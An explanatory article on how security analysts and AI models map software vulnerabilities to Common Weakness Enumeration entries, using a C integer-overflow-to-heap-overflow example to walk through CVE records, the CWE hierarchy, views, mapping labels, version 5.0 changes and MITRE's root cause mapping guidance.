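# Mapping software bugs to the Common Weakness Enumeration with AI models

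## What it means to name the category of a bug

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public, numbered list of the kinds of mistake that make software and hardware vulnerable to attack. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains it with help from vendors, academics and government agencies. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, lists 956 kinds, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Mapping a bug to the CWE means choosing the entry that names the mistake behind it. Security analysts have done this by hand for about twenty years, and AI models now do some of this work. In both cases, the choice of entry depends on which part of the bug one takes to be the mistake.

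### One bug and several names for it

The following lines of C load a list of items from a file. Each item takes 16 bytes, and the file also contains the number of items.

```c
uint32_t count = read_u32(file);      /* number of items, taken from the file */
uint32_t size  = count * 16;          /* bytes needed for all of them */
char *table = malloc(size);           /* reserve that much memory */
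for (uint32_t i = 0; i < count; i++)
    memcpy(table + 16 * (size_t)i, next_item(file), 16);
```

The variable `size` has 32 bits, so the largest number it can hold is 4,294,967,295. Anything larger wraps round to zero and counts up from there. An attacker can prepare a file with a count of 268,435,457. Sixteen times that number is 4,294,967,312, 16 more than 2³², so `size` becomes 16. `malloc` then reserves 16 bytes, enough for one item, but the loop still runs on the original count. Its first pass fills the reserved space, and its second writes into memory that the program uses for something else. As MITRE's *CWE-122* explains, that memory may hold pointers to functions the program will call later, and an attacker who overwrites one can make the program run code the attacker chooses.

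Real programs have contained almost the same lines. MITRE's *CWE-190* reproduces an excerpt from version 3.3 of OpenSSH, the remote-login software, that multiplies the number of responses by the size of a pointer. With 1,073,741,824 responses and four-byte pointers, the product is 2³², which wraps to zero, so the program allocates an empty buffer and then starts writing responses into it.

At least four names fit the bug. "Integer overflow" (CWE-190) describes the multiplication, whose result can wrap around to a smaller number, which the rest of the code doesn't allow for. "Heap overflow" (CWE-122) describes the copy, because the loop writes past the end of the memory that `malloc` allocated on the heap. "Out-of-bounds write" (CWE-787) describes the same copy more broadly. The definition in GCVE's *CWE-787*, a page of a European vulnerability database that reproduces the CWE text, covers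 writes before the start or past the end of a buffer anywhere in memory. "Improper input validation" (CWE-20) describes the initial failure to check whether a number from an untrusted file was plausible before accepting it.

All four statements are true of the code, and the CWE links them. MITRE lists heap overflow as a more specific kind of out-of-bounds write. The Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, an older classification that the CWE absorbed, places integer overflow under improper input validation. One of the real cases MITRE cites for integer overflow is a JavaScript engine in which a missing length check led to an integer overflow, which led to a buffer smaller than expected, which led to a heap overflow. MITRE calls such a sequence a chain, and it has given the combination in the C example its own entry, "Integer Overflow to Buffer Overflow". But in *CWE-680*, MITRE warns against using that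 entry for real vulnerabilities because naming each weakness separately would be more precise.

Ordinary usage doesn't determine a bug's category either, because people use the same terms differently. MITRE notes in a comment on terminology that many people use "buffer overflow" to mean a write past the end of a buffer, others include writes before its beginning, and still others include reads. Some people treat "overflow" and "wraparound" as synonyms, while others distinguish them.

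Published records file bugs that begin with an integer overflow under different CWE numbers. A flaw in the image editor GIMP, made public in July 2026, came from multiplying two dimensions from an image header before reserving memory. If both are at their maximum of 65,535, the product is too large for a standard signed 32-bit integer. The record is labelled CWE-190 in the copy on the *Common Weakness Enumeration* pages of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. A Microsoft record from August 2026 begins "Integer overflow or wraparound", yet GCVE's *CWE-122* page lists it among the heap overflows. In September the security company VulnCheck labelled a flaw in the video tool MKVToolNix CWE-680, the entry that MITRE advises against, according to the copy of the record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* pages. The bugs differ, so the different labels may be partly justified.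 The GIMP record mentions only a crash, for example, which gives little reason to label it a heap overflow. A record can also carry more than one identifier, so the Microsoft bug may have a second label. Still, anyone counting bugs that begin with an integer overflow would have to look under all three numbers.

For out-of-bounds writes, MITRE advises looking for the error that led to the write. In the C example, this points to the multiplication.

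### From discovery to public record

In the CWE, a weakness is a kind of mistake or condition in a product that can lead to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is an exploitable fault in a particular product that arises from one or more weaknesses. Unchecked multiplication before a memory allocation is a weakness wherever it occurs. Once a company ships an image viewer containing the five lines above, they are a vulnerability in that viewer. The attack is the crafted file and what the attacker does with it. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, an anniversary report from September 2026, notes that before the CWE existed, some descriptions of security problems named the method of attack or the consequence but left out the condition that made the attack possible. Descriptions of this kind, such as "Heap overflow lets attackers run code", are still common.

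Suppose a researcher finds the bug in the image viewer. So that other people can look it up and refer to it, the researcher needs a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which keeps the international list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. A CVE record is the public entry for one vulnerability, with a short description and its own number, such as CVE-2026-66757 for the GIMP flaw. The organisations that may issue these records are called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Many are vendors that number the bugs in their own products. Others are open-source projects, research groups, bug bounty companies or national response teams.

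The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, the first opportunity to assign a CVE ID. A vendor that is not a CNA can request an ID from MITRE, a CNA of last resort, and so can the researcher if the vendor refuses or doesn't answer. MITRE warns that a request may stall unless it includes, among other things, the "problem types", so someone has often proposed a category before the bug has a CVE ID.

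The CNA then decides whether there is a vulnerability, and whether there is more than one. The rules illustrate this with the same pattern as the C example. If a buffer overflow occurs only when an integer overflow occurs, the CNA should treat the two as a single vulnerability. The image viewer's bug therefore gets one CVE number, although at least two weaknesses contributed to it. Much of the later trouble with labels arises because CVE numbers count faults that can be fixed independently, while CWE identifiers (the numbers of CWE entries, such as CWE-190) name kinds of mistake, so the two need not correspond one to one.

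Until publication, the CVE number has the status "reserved". Once the CNA has disclosed the bug, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record must name at least one affected product, describe the vulnerability in prose, refer to at least one public source and identify the vulnerability's type. The CVE Program says that CNAs should use the CWE to identify the type, and it lets them list several types or causes. Because "should" is weaker than "must", a CNA that states the type in plain words without a CWE identifier still meets the minimum. Any identifier has its own field in the machine-readable record, and researchers collect that field when they build a data set.

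After the CNA has published a record, other organisations, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* page calls authorised data publishers, can add to it. The best-known additions are in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where the US standards agency NIST takes in every CVE record and supplies further data, including severity scores, lists of affected products and CWE identifiers. NIST long aimed to do this for all records but gave up that aim on 15 April 2026. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had risen by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and that its staff could not keep pace even though they worked through nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any previous year. NIST now adds data immediately only to records that meet its priority criteria and leaves the rest for later or for users to request. A bug in a little-known image viewer may well have no CWE label except the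 one its CNA chose.

### What a model has to do

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can be used to answer questions or sort documents. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, such as an instruction followed by a bug description. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one task, such as thousands of bug descriptions paired with their CWE identifiers.

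Researchers have given such models two different tasks, and results on one are a poor guide to results on the other. In the first, the model gets a written description, usually the one in the CVE record, and has to name the weakness. Its only information about the bug is what the description contains. The CVE Program recommends that a record contain enough information to tell a vulnerability apart from similar ones, which a CNA can often provide without mentioning the faulty line. The GIMP description is detailed and gives the two header fields, their maximum values and the multiplication. For the C example, a CNA could write that a heap-based buffer overflow in the image viewer lets attackers execute code through a crafted file. That would be accurate, but neither an analyst nor a model could recover the multiplication from it.

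In the second task, the model gets source code that includes the multiplication but doesn't flag it. The model has to work out that `count` comes from an untrusted file, that the arithmetic is 32 bits wide, and that the loop depends on `count`, not `size`. In a real program, these facts may be in three different files. If the excerpt begins at the call to `malloc`, it omits the integer overflow and shows only the heap overflow.

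Both tasks differ from detection, which means determining whether a piece of code has a vulnerability. A tool can detect a bug without being able to name it. Testing a program from outside with many unusual inputs sometimes turns up evidence of an integer overflow, but MITRE cautions that without access to the code such tests may not distinguish this weakness from others, and that someone then has to diagnose the problem by hand. AddressSanitizer, a widely used tool that adds memory checks to a program as it compiles, has a related limit. According to MITRE, tools of this type report the error condition and not the original mistake. Run on the C example, AddressSanitizer would stop the program at the second pass of the loop and report a write past a heap buffer, which would detect the bug but at best partly name the mistake.

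A good score at naming weaknesses from CVE descriptions is not evidence that a model could have found any of the bugs itself, because each description reports a bug that someone has already found.

### What the identifier is for

The oldest use of these categories is statistics. By 2006 the CVE team had tracked the types of error behind published vulnerabilities for five years, and the CVE Program (2006) released a longer analysis of the trends to support the new CWE project. Today MITRE publishes an annual Top 25 of the most dangerous software weaknesses, based on how common each weakness is and the average severity of the resulting vulnerabilities. It also publishes a top ten of the weaknesses behind vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. These rankings depend on how people assign the labels. If half of all CNAs filed bugs like the C example under CWE-190 and the other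 half under CWE-122, neither count would include all such bugs, and a change in how CNAs label bugs would look like a change in the software. In a podcast about the 2025 list, MITRE staff said that the quality of the labels affects the list's accuracy.

The identifier is also used for prevention, so the choice among the four names has practical consequences. For integer overflow, MITRE recommends range checks on numeric input, close attention to compiler warnings, and safe-arithmetic libraries such as SafeInt. For heap overflow, it recommends languages and compilers that check bounds automatically, along with defences that make memory corruption harder to exploit, such as placing a program's parts at unpredictable addresses. A company that found two hundred heap overflows in its records might reasonably spend its money on the heap overflow measures. If most of them had begun with a multiplication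 that overflowed, the integer overflow measures would have been cheaper and closer to the cause.

A third use is comparing tools. Companies that sell code scanners had their own names for what their scanners found, so a buyer could not easily tell whether two products detected the same kinds of bugs. One of the CWE's original goals was to provide a baseline for evaluating security tools.

Most recently, CVE records have been used in work on AI models. Researchers who want to train or test a model on this task need many bugs with known answers, and CVE records supply them. In a test, the identifier in the record becomes the reference label, the answer that counts as correct. If a model answers "integer overflow" for the C example, its score may therefore depend on which of several defensible labels a CNA picked. People in the field know about this problem, and one of the talks on the CWE at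 the VulnCon conference in April 2026 dealt with how accurate labels affect the performance of machine-learning models. Models have also begun to help produce the labels and lists. *Mapping the Root Causes of CVEs*, an episode of the CVE Program's podcast We Speak CVE, includes a language-model tool among the aids available to CNAs. MITRE reports that a system called LLM-HyPZ helped pick out hardware-related CVE records for its 2025 list of important hardware weaknesses.

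### Where the list came from

MITRE launched the CVE list in 1999, and its staff soon sorted the entries into rough groups. According to MITRE's *History* page, these groups were good enough for running the CVE list but too coarse to describe what code-scanning products could do. In 2005, MITRE revised them into a working document called the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers, or PLOVER. This work was part of a NIST project to measure such products, which the US Department of Homeland Security sponsored.

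PLOVER sorted more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities from the CVE list into about 290 types of weakness, fault and flaw, though a surviving text of MITRE's *PLOVER* gives the number of examples as "over 1400". It grouped the types into 28 broader categories (Martin, Barnum and Christey, 2007). The types were therefore based on what analysts had seen go wrong rather than on a single principle of division.

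The first public draft of the CWE followed on 15 March 2006, and the CWE got its own website that September. Successive drafts added material from other sources, including the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms and CLASP, a secure development guide from the company Secure Software. The entry for heap overflow came from CLASP in July 2006. MITRE's own team added the combined entry for an integer overflow that leads to a buffer overflow in April 2008. Merging lists that different people had made for different purposes probably caused entries to overlap, and part of the work since then has gone into defining how the entries relate. Version 1.0, released in September 2008, arranged the same material in two ways, one for software developers and one for researchers.

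## How the Common Weakness Enumeration is organised

The arrangement for researchers in version 1.0 became the main structure of the CWE. It is called View-1000, and a view is a selection and arrangement of entries for one purpose. It connects almost every weakness to more general entries above it and more specific ones below. Heap overflow and out-of-bounds write are on one branch, and integer overflow is on another.

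### From pillar to variant

Each weakness has one of four abstraction levels. On MITRE's *CWE VIEW* page for View-1000, a pillar is the most abstract kind of weakness, a theme for everything beneath it. A class is still very abstract and usually applies to any language or technology. A base weakness is mostly independent of a particular technology too, but it has enough detail to suggest how to detect and prevent the mistake. A variant belongs to a certain type of product, typically one language or technology. The memory entries from the C example lie on a branch that runs through all four levels:

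```
CWE-664  Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime      pillar
  CWE-118  Incorrect Access of Indexable Resource                 class
    CWE-119  Improper Restriction of Operations within
             the Bounds of a Memory Buffer                        class
      CWE-787  Out-of-bounds Write                                base
        CWE-121  Stack-based Buffer Overflow                      variant
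        CWE-122  Heap-based Buffer Overflow                       variant
```

An indexable resource is anything a program addresses by position, such as an array or a file. CWE-119 narrows this to memory buffers, and CWE-787 narrows it again to out-of-bounds writes, while CWE-125 covers out-of-bounds reads. The last step depends on whether the buffer is on the stack, which holds a function's local variables, or on the heap, where `malloc` reserved memory in the C example.

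MITRE describes the steps between levels using five dimensions: behaviour (what the code does), property (what is wrong, such as "improper" or "missing"), resource (what the code acts on), language and technology. A class typically specifies one or two of behaviour, property and resource. A base weakness specifies two or three of the five dimensions, and a variant three to five. A child therefore describes the same mistake as its parent but specifies more about it. For example, CWE-787 narrows the behaviour in CWE-119 from any operation to a write, and CWE-122 narrows the resource in CWE-787 from any buffer to a heap buffer.

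An entry's abstraction level is a judgement about that entry alone and doesn't show how far it is from the top of the hierarchy. CWE-118 is the parent of CWE-119, but both are classes. Some base weaknesses sit directly under the pillar for improper access control, without a class in between, and one of them has other base weaknesses as children. Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Views*, part of a practitioners' guide to ranking vulnerabilities, puts the greatest depth before version 5.0 at six levels, with only four under the pillar for incorrect calculation. An answer can therefore be one step too general and still have the right abstraction level.

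Steve Christey, who worked on the list at MITRE, acknowledged in *The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views* (2008) that the team had not formally defined the levels of the hierarchy. He wrote that for each entry with no weakness above it, the team looked for the behaviour that all its instances shared and the resource they acted on, then restated both in more general terms until they matched an existing entry.

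One of Christey's examples is CWE-560. On Unix systems, a C programmer calls `umask()` to specify which permissions new files should lack, and `chmod()` to specify which permissions a file should have. A programmer who gives `umask()` a number meant for `chmod()` may end up with files that anyone can open. The mistake is specific to C and Unix systems, so the team made it a variant. Its parent became CWE-687, the more general mistake of calling a function with a wrongly specified argument. Christey noted that CWE-687 was also listed as a variant but was arguably a base or a class, since it isn't specific to any one technology. Entries that the team could not generalise further became pillars.

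### Entries with several parents

Some weaknesses are narrower kinds of two broader ones. A heap overflow (CWE-122) is both an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) and an access to memory after the end of a buffer (CWE-788), so MITRE lists both as its parents. Unlike CWE-787, CWE-788 covers reads as well as writes, but only past the end of the buffer.

The parents can be much further apart than that. Risk Based Prioritization shows that a hard-coded credential (CWE-798), such as a password in the program's own code, has three parents under three pillars. It is a weak credential, which falls under access control. It also takes control over security away from the administrator, which falls under coding standards. And its value is fixed when it should change, which falls under protection mechanisms.

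View-1000 is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that its links run from child to parent and following them upwards never leads back to the starting point. Unlike in a tree, an entry can have several parents and therefore several routes to the top. For example, CWE-1262, which concerns access to hardware registers, appears both directly under the access control pillar and two steps below it. The guide corrects a paper on benchmarking vulnerability tools that described View-1000 as ten rooted trees. The difference matters when measuring how far apart two entries are, because there may be several routes between them.

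### Chains, composites and peers

A parent link means "is a kind of", so it cannot show that an integer overflow leads to a heap overflow, because neither is a kind of the other. MITRE uses the link "can precede" and its reverse, "can follow", for this. A chain is a sequence of weaknesses that the program must reach one after another to become exploitable. A composite is a set of weaknesses that must all be present at the same time, and "requires" links join it to its parts. A peer link joins two similar entries when neither is more general than the other.

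Before MITRE separated "leads to" from "is a kind of" in the CWE, mixing the two relationships hid at least one duplicate entry. Text strings in C end with a zero byte, and if it is missing, later code may run past the end of the string. Drafts of the CWE had two entries for this mistake. "Miscalculated Null Termination" (CWE-132) was a child of incorrect calculation, and "Improper Null Termination" (CWE-170) was in a grouping for special characters and the like. According to Christey, placing CWE-132 under incorrect calculation actually described a chain, in which a wrong calculation leads to a missing zero byte. When the team arranged entries by behaviour and resource, the two ended up in the same place.

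Other cases, such as CWE-568, remained unresolved. This entry describes a Java clean-up method that fails to call the version it inherits. In version 1.0 it had two parents, one for not following a specification and one for not releasing a resource properly. Christey thought it could be a composite, because both faults are present, or a chain, because ignoring the specification causes the improper release. Christey suspected that many entries with several parents reflected such differences of perspective, but the team had no time to investigate before the release.

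MITRE intends every active weakness in View-1000 to have at least one parent or child link, but its notes on the view set no such target for "can precede" links. In version 5.0, the entry for heap overflow has two parents but no link to a weakness that can precede it. Such links matter for root cause mapping, which is the search for the mistake behind a vulnerability.

The C example shows how this can lead people to miss the underlying error. MITRE advises people to look for the error behind an out-of-bounds write by using the "can follow" links of CWE-787. In version 4.19, all four of these links lead to mistakes with pointers, such as using one that the program never initialised, and none leads to integer overflow. Yet the real cases on the same page include a font library in which an integer wraparound made a buffer too small, which led to an out-of-bounds write. An analyst or program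 that relied on the direct links from CWE-787 would miss the multiplication in the C example.

### What each view leaves out

CWE Version 5.0 has 58 views. Many of the views listed on MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* page match an outside document, such as a coding standard or a top-ten list. Four general-purpose views matter more for mapping.

| View | Weaknesses | Arrangement | Place of heap overflow (CWE-122) |
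|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, Complete Weakness Hierarchy | 954 of 956 | 10 pillars, many levels | Under CWE-787 and CWE-788 |
| 1400, Software Assurance Trends | All | 22 groupings, two levels | Under memory safety |
| 699, Software Development | About 400 | Groupings, two levels | Absent; CWE-787 is the nearest |
| 1003, Simplified Mapping | 130 of 943 (version 4.17) | Two levels | Absent; CWE-787 is the nearest |

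A grouping collects related entries under a topic, such as "Memory Buffer Errors" for CWE-787 in View-699, whereas a pillar or a class is itself a mistake. View-699 is organised around concepts that software developers use, according to MITRE's *CWE VIEW* page for it, and its second level consists of base weaknesses. View-1400 is for research into trends across large amounts of software, for example into which weaknesses a safer programming language would eliminate.

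View-1003 has the most influence on published labels because it exists for databases such as the NVD. MITRE's *CWE VIEW* page for View-1003 describes it as incomplete by design. MITRE limited it to the most common weaknesses to make it easy to navigate, which makes labels less precise. Under CWE-119, for example, it has only four entries, including CWE-787, and nothing below them. An analyst using this view therefore cannot label a bug as a heap overflow, even if they know it is one.

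GCVE's *Out-of-bounds Write* page includes a 2022 record of a stack overflow in an H3C router. Its only label is CWE-787, the closest entry in View-1003. An Adobe record from November 2025 describes a heap-based buffer overflow and has both CWE-122 and CWE-787. Two labellers, one using the full list and one using View-1003, would produce this pair, though the record alone doesn't prove that they did. A model that answers CWE-121 for the H3C bug is more precise than the record, but a test that requires the same number would mark it wrong.

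The choice of view also affects how hard the task is and which mistakes count as near misses. Choosing among 130 entries is easier than choosing among 956, so an accuracy figure means little without the list of possible answers. An entry's parent can also differ between views. In View-1000, CWE-119 is a child of CWE-118, but in View-700, which preserves the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, GCVE's *Improper Restriction of Operations within the Bounds of a Memory Buffer* page lists its parent as CWE-20, improper input validation. Labelling a CWE-119 bug as CWE-20 is therefore one step off in View-700 but puts the bug on a different branch in View-1000.

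### Which entries MITRE permits as answers

Each entry has a mapping label that shows whether people should map real vulnerabilities to it. Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Relationships* lists the four labels: allowed, allowed with review, discouraged and prohibited. "Discouraged" means people should not use the entry, and "prohibited" means they must not.

Mapping a bug to a view or a grouping is prohibited because neither is a weakness. Views and groupings are numbered in the same series as weaknesses, so a reader cannot tell from the numbers alone that CWE-1218 is a grouping and CWE-787 is a weakness. Version 5.0 has 956 weaknesses, 396 groupings and 58 views, so nearly a third of the numbers can never be a correct answer. A model that has learned CWE numbers from text on the web could easily produce one of these, but a program can catch the error by looking up the number.

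The discouraged entries cause more trouble because they are real weaknesses and often true of the bug. The standard examples are CWE-20 and CWE-200, both classes, which MITRE discourages for different reasons. CWE-20, improper input validation, is too easy to choose. Many attacks arrive as input of some kind, so the entry fits many reports whose writers knew little about the bug. One of its more precise children, CWE-1284, covers input that should specify a quantity, which describes the missing check on `count` in the C example. CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, tends to name the result of a mistake instead of the mistake itself. A missing permission check, an out-of-bounds read and a careless error message can all reveal secrets, and an analyst who files them all under CWE-200 doesn't record which of these caused the exposure.

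CWE-119 is also discouraged, for much the same reasons as CWE-20, but people still use it. GCVE counts 18,610 vulnerabilities that refer to CWE-119, compared with 17,018 for CWE-787 and 5,837 for CWE-121 (*Stack-based Buffer Overflow*). This is partly because many of the records are older than the mapping notes, which first appear in the change logs of these memory entries in June 2023. But a July 2025 record that explicitly describes a stack-based buffer overflow in a Tenda router is labelled only CWE-119 in GCVE's copy.

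The advice is not entirely consistent either. View-1003, which MITRE designed for vulnerability databases, has CWE-20, CWE-119 and CWE-200 as top-level entries, even though MITRE discourages mapping bugs to any of them. The advice also changes over time. CWE-787 was "allowed" in version 4.19, in December 2025, but "allowed with review" by version 5.0, because one of its children might fit better. A data set built in 2025 may therefore contain thousands of reference labels that were acceptable then but now need review.

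MITRE prefers mapping bugs to bases or variants. But it warns in its notes on CWE-122 against forcing a bug into a lower-level entry just to meet that preference, so a more general entry is sometimes correct.

### What version 5.0 changed

Version 5.0 contains nearly the same weaknesses as its predecessor. MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) lists 16 new weaknesses and three retired ones. The publication format changed much more, and 1,179 of the 1,477 entries of all kinds had what MITRE counts as major changes.

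The most visible change is that MITRE now calls categories "groupings", because people had long confused categories with classes. Older papers and data sets use the old term, as does the View-1000 page in places. View-1000 was called "Research Concepts" until October 2026, and the front page of the list still uses that name.

The format also adds a "Technical_Nuance" field for short explanations of fine distinctions, which were previously scattered through an entry's notes or missing. A new "Dimensions" field records the behaviour, resource and other aspects of a weakness as separate values, which readers previously had to infer from the prose. Links can have dimensions too, so a parent link can record, for example, that the child concerns a more specific resource. A new link, "Overlaps", joins entries whose scopes partly overlap when neither is the parent of the other.

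Software that reads the old format may fail on version 5.0, so MITRE published version 4.21 on the same day with parallel content in the old format. Some of the new information appears there only as notes or in reduced form. A model that looks up related entries in version 4.21 may find an overlap described in a sentence, where version 5.0 has a link that a program can follow. Two researchers who each download the October 2026 list can therefore end up with different data.

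### The objection from the Bugs Framework

The new dimensions resemble an idea that researchers at NIST had already developed much further in the Bugs Framework, a formal scheme for describing software faults. The researchers, led by Irena Bojanova, argue that CWE entries overlap, leave gaps and are often unclear about what causes what. In the framework, a weakness consists of a cause, an operation and a consequence, each chosen from a fixed list. A vulnerability is a series of weaknesses in which the consequence of one is the cause of the next. The C example would be described roughly as a multiplication that wraps round and gives the wrong size, an allocation that therefore reserves too little memory, and a write past the end of that memory.

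The memory entries support the complaints about both overlaps and gaps. MITRE's first code example for CWE-122 reserves 256 bytes on the heap and copies a user's text into them without checking its length. This is a heap overflow, but it also exactly fits the name of CWE-120, "Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input". In version 4.19, both entries were children of CWE-787 and neither was above the other, so the rule of choosing the most specific entry doesn't clearly decide between them. They overlap because the children of CWE-787 are defined by different things. CWE-120 is defined by what the programmer forgot, CWE-121 and CWE-122 by where the buffer is, and CWE-124 by the direction of the write.

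The same mixture produces gaps. A program can read or write outside a buffer, before its start or past its end, on the heap or on the stack, which makes eight combinations. As of version 4.19, only two of these had their own entries, one for writing past the end of a heap buffer and one for writing past the end of a stack buffer. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was a read past the end of a heap buffer, and the closest entries for it don't specify the heap.

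Filling in all eight combinations would make the list tidier but longer and harder to use, and a heap over-read and a stack over-read need much the same repair. MITRE built the CWE from reported errors and has never promised that its entries exclude one another. Its notes on View-1000 suggest that chains and composites may explain why mutually exclusive entries are so difficult to achieve. Overlap is at most a nuisance for someone looking for advice on prevention, but it does more harm in statistics and in tests of AI models, where each bug usually has to count under one CWE number.

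Version 5.0 partly addresses the criticism. With the "Overlaps" link, MITRE acknowledges that entries can overlap, though it calls this uncommon. But MITRE has not yet applied the link to the case above. In version 5.0, CWE-122 has its two parent links and no overlap link to CWE-120, so anyone designing a test to accept either answer would still have to identify the overlap themselves.

Dimensions could eventually expose gaps, because anyone could list the combinations of values and see which have no entry. That requires every entry to draw on the same set of values, as in the Bugs Framework. The first dimensions look more like fragments of the entries' titles. According to GCVE, the resource property is "within the Bounds" for CWE-119 and "Out-of-bounds" for CWE-787. Both entries concern access outside the bounds, so a program comparing the two values would find a difference that doesn't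 exist. The version 5.0 change log for CWE-122 lists a new description and diagram but no dimensions, so dimensions don't yet distinguish a heap overflow from its parent entry.

Version 5.0 does less to address the complaint about causes than any of the others. MITRE's examples of dimensions are behaviour, resource, technology and property, and none of these covers what made the mistake possible. That information still has to come from the "can precede" links.

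## How a person maps a vulnerability to its root cause

Root cause mapping usually begins with a few sentences in a CVE record, which mostly describe the attack rather than the mistake that allowed it. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* (March 2024) explains how to find the words that describe the mistake and match them to a CWE entry. MITRE wrote it mainly for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), and acknowledged that the people who handle vulnerabilities were not yet mapping root causes accurately at scale.

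### Separating the weakness from the attack

The analyst first sorts the phrases in the description. Some describe what the attacker achieves, such as "gain privileges" or "execute malicious code", which MITRE calls technical impacts. Others, such as "unauthenticated remote attacker" or "admin user", describe the conditions for an attack, which MITRE calls exploitation prerequisites. Weakness phrases, such as "missing authentication" or "improper bounds check", describe something wrong with the product, and only these are a proper basis for choosing a CWE entry.

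MITRE's practice sentence is about an invented product. It breaks down like this:

| Phrase | Type |
|---|---|
| "Insecure Direct Object Reference (IDOR)" | Weakness |
| "in MyProduct 10.1 to 10.6" | Affected product |
| "unauthenticated attacker" | Prerequisite |
| "read sensitive data" | Technical impact |
| "execute specific commands and functions with full admin rights" | Technical impact |
| "via the page parameter to the /api/xyz API endpoint" | Location |

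The product and the location help people find the bug, but only "insecure direct object reference" describes a mistake. In this kind of bug, a program takes the identifier of a file or record from a user's request and returns the item without checking that the user is allowed to access it. For example, someone could read a stranger's invoice by changing 1041 to 1042 in a web address. In MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping Guidance*, a 2021 page of worked examples, a keyword search for the term leads to CWE-639, "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key".

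An analyst who started from one of the other phrases might have chosen a different weakness, such as CWE-306, missing authentication, for "unauthenticated attacker", or CWE-200, which MITRE discourages using, for "read sensitive data". MITRE warns that people can mistake prerequisites for access control weaknesses. The attacker may have needed no login because the vendor meant the page to be public. But the sentence is also consistent with a missing login check, and there is some reason to suspect one if strangers can run functions with full admin rights. The analyst would have to examine the product or ask the vendor to find out.

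Newcomers find this step hard. Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, said in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026) that people sometimes choose a CWE entry based on a vulnerability's outcome rather than the condition that caused it.

Sorting phrases doesn't separate an early mistake from a later one, though. MITRE counts "stack-based buffer overflow" as a weakness phrase, yet an overflow may result from a wrongly calculated size. When one weakness creates the conditions for another, MITRE calls the earlier one "primary" and the later one "resultant". In the C example, the multiplication causes the heap overflow, which in turn lets the attacker run code.

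### Finding and comparing entries

The analyst can then search the CWE website for the weakness phrase, which is quick if the phrase is a standard name. For example, a search for "xss" (cross-site scripting) returns CWE-79 first. The second result, CWE-725, is only a grouping of weaknesses. Adding `inurl:definitions` to the search restricts it to the pages of individual entries.

Searching for part of a phrase can lead to the wrong CWE entry. In MITRE's example of a "stack-based buffer over-read", searching for "stack-based" leads to CWE-121, but "overflow" in that entry's name implies a write, and this bug is a read. Searching for "buffer over-read" leads to CWE-126, which fits.

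If no keyword works, the analyst can work down through a view. View-699 covers software, and View-1194 groups about 100 hardware weaknesses by topic. For unusual bugs, MITRE suggests starting at the ten pillars of View-1000 and working down.

MITRE's fullest worked example combines keyword searches with moving down the CWE hierarchy. The CVE description said only "improper access control", which matches CWE-284, a pillar. An advisory from the security company Excellium added that the software did not perform authorisation checks, which led the analyst to CWE-285, "Improper Authorization". In CWE names, "improper" covers both missing and incorrect. Because the advisory described a lack of authorisation, the analyst could move down to CWE-862, "Missing Authorization". None of the entries below it fitted better. The advisory also mentioned that the identifiers increased one at a time, which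 made them easy to guess, and a search for "predictable" led to CWE-340. MITRE mapped the vulnerability to both CWE-862 and CWE-340.

MITRE pointed out that the candidates changed with each new detail. It also noted that the analyst had to know what an insecure direct object reference was and infer that sequential numbers are predictable, neither of which follows mechanically from the text. MITRE also found CWE-639, the entry for exactly this sort of bug, during the search. It left that entry out of the answer without giving a reason, though another analyst could reasonably have kept it.

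After finding a candidate, the analyst compares it with its parents, children and peers, and reads its mapping label and notes. The notes sometimes name an alternative. For CWE-190, MITRE suggests considering CWE-191, integer underflow, when the result is below the minimum value, as when a program subtracts one from an unsigned zero. A base or variant is preferable, but a class is acceptable if no base or variant is accurate. CWE-862, the final mapping in the example above, is a class.

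Finally, MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Quick Tips* recommends checking the choice with a team member who has different skills and experience. Someone who tests websites will recognise an insecure direct object reference but may overlook a 32-bit multiplication, and a C programmer may do the reverse. If there is still no suitable entry, the analyst may have found a gap in the CWE and can propose a new one.

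### Solving the C example

Suppose the only evidence is a CNA's description that a heap-based buffer overflow in the image viewer lets attackers execute code through a crafted file. The phrase "heap-based buffer overflow" describes the weakness and matches CWE-122 exactly, so CWE-122 is the right answer on that evidence.

With the source code, the analyst can see more. The program accepts `count` from the file without a check (CWE-1284), the multiplication wraps round (CWE-190), the program therefore reserves too little memory (CWE-131), and the loop writes past the end of it (CWE-122, a kind of CWE-787). MITRE gives the same four numbers in the same order for the flaw in the JavaScript engine. The main candidates answer different questions about the bug:

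| Entry | Level | Mapping label | Question | Answer in the C example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-190 | Base | Allowed | Which operation gave a wrong value? | `count * 16`, in 32 bits |
| CWE-131 | Base | Allowed | Was the size of the buffer wrong? | Yes, 16 bytes instead of 4,294,967,312 |
| CWE-122 | Variant | Allowed | What did the program do to memory, and where? | It wrote past the end of a heap buffer |
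| CWE-787 | Base | Allowed with review | What did the program do to memory? | It wrote outside a buffer |
| CWE-680 | Chain | Discouraged | Did an integer overflow lead to a buffer overflow? | Yes |

The definitions and labels for CWE-131 and CWE-680 are those of version 4.19.1, from January 2026, and the others are those of version 5.0.

CWE-787 is the easiest to eliminate, because CWE-122 is more specific and equally accurate. CWE-680 describes the whole sequence, but MITRE advises against using it. It also doesn't specify a write or the heap, because MITRE defines it as CWE-190 followed by CWE-119, and CWE-119 is also a discouraged entry.

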